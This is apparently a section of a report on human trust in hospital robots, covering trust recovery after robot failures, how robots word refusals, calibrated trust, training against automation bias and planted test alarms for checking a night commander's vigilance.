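*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites earlier work which found that trust falls most after a robot's first failure and less after later ones. The paper suggests that people adapt more easily to a robot that keeps failing in the same way than to one whose failures vary. It also describes logistics professionals who came to trust an AI planning system more over time, although it remained imperfect, because they learned to anticipate its suggestions and make small corrections.

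Ordinary success may be enough to restore trust after a failure. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed people online videos of a robot picking up and placing objects. After each video, people bet money either on the robot's next attempt or on a coin toss. After a failure, further successes restored their confidence without any apology or explanation. Bets are better evidence than questionnaire answers, but these people watched only a few short videos and had no samples to lose.

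*When Robots Say No* (2025) reports mixed evidence on whether apologies, explanations and other deliberate repairs restore trust. It also points out that a refusal can damage trust more than a mistake, because people may hold the robot responsible for choosing not to help. If the fleet manager rejects an order to use lift B, the message "lift B is reserved for a patient" would therefore be better than "request denied".

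Restoring trust is desirable only if the robot deserves it. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) recommends keeping trust sufficient for the task instead of raising it as far as possible. Its proposed framework would measure signs of trust during the work and adapt the robots' behaviour accordingly. The framework is untested, but its aim suits a hospital. A nurse may be right to trust Robot 7 with linen but carry urgent samples by hand until a lift fault is repaired.

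### Training with failures and test alarms

Training can teach people how reliable a system is. Before Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, participants practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after every wrong decision. Their estimates of the alarm system's hits and mistakes were then usually close to the truth. But people with the same information about its reliability still used very different strategies.

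The 2010 review, however, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Training with deliberate failures may still be worthwhile if it gives commanders practice in recognising particular mistakes, such as a read-back with the wrong transfer. It would be risky to assume that a morning's training still keeps a commander checking five months later.

Changes during the work itself have better support. Alternating reliability helped people catch failures in the 1993 experiment, but no hospital would deliberately make its robots less reliable to keep the commander alert. Handing a task back to the operator from time to time is more practical. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* gives this as an example of how to prevent complacency and describes the experimental evidence as well understood. This is another reason to let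 the commander decide when some of the linen robots leave the basement.

Test alarms might have a similar effect, depending on their design, but this is an inference from those experiments. One extra false alarm each night would lower the share of real ones from 16 to 14 percent. If the test instead showed a recorded image of a blocked fire door, a commander who checked every alarm would find something in about two out of seven, instead of one out of six. The software would have to end the test before the commander sent a porter, and a real alarm would have to interrupt it.

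The hospital could test read-backs in the same way, by occasionally showing a wrong lift and blocking the order whatever the commander answers. It should explain the test immediately afterwards, or the commander may lose trust in speech control over a planted error. If the commander caught 27 of 30 errors in a month of nightly tests, the true catch rate could still be anywhere from roughly 75 to 97 percent, so the hospital would need several months of tests to notice a gradual decline.
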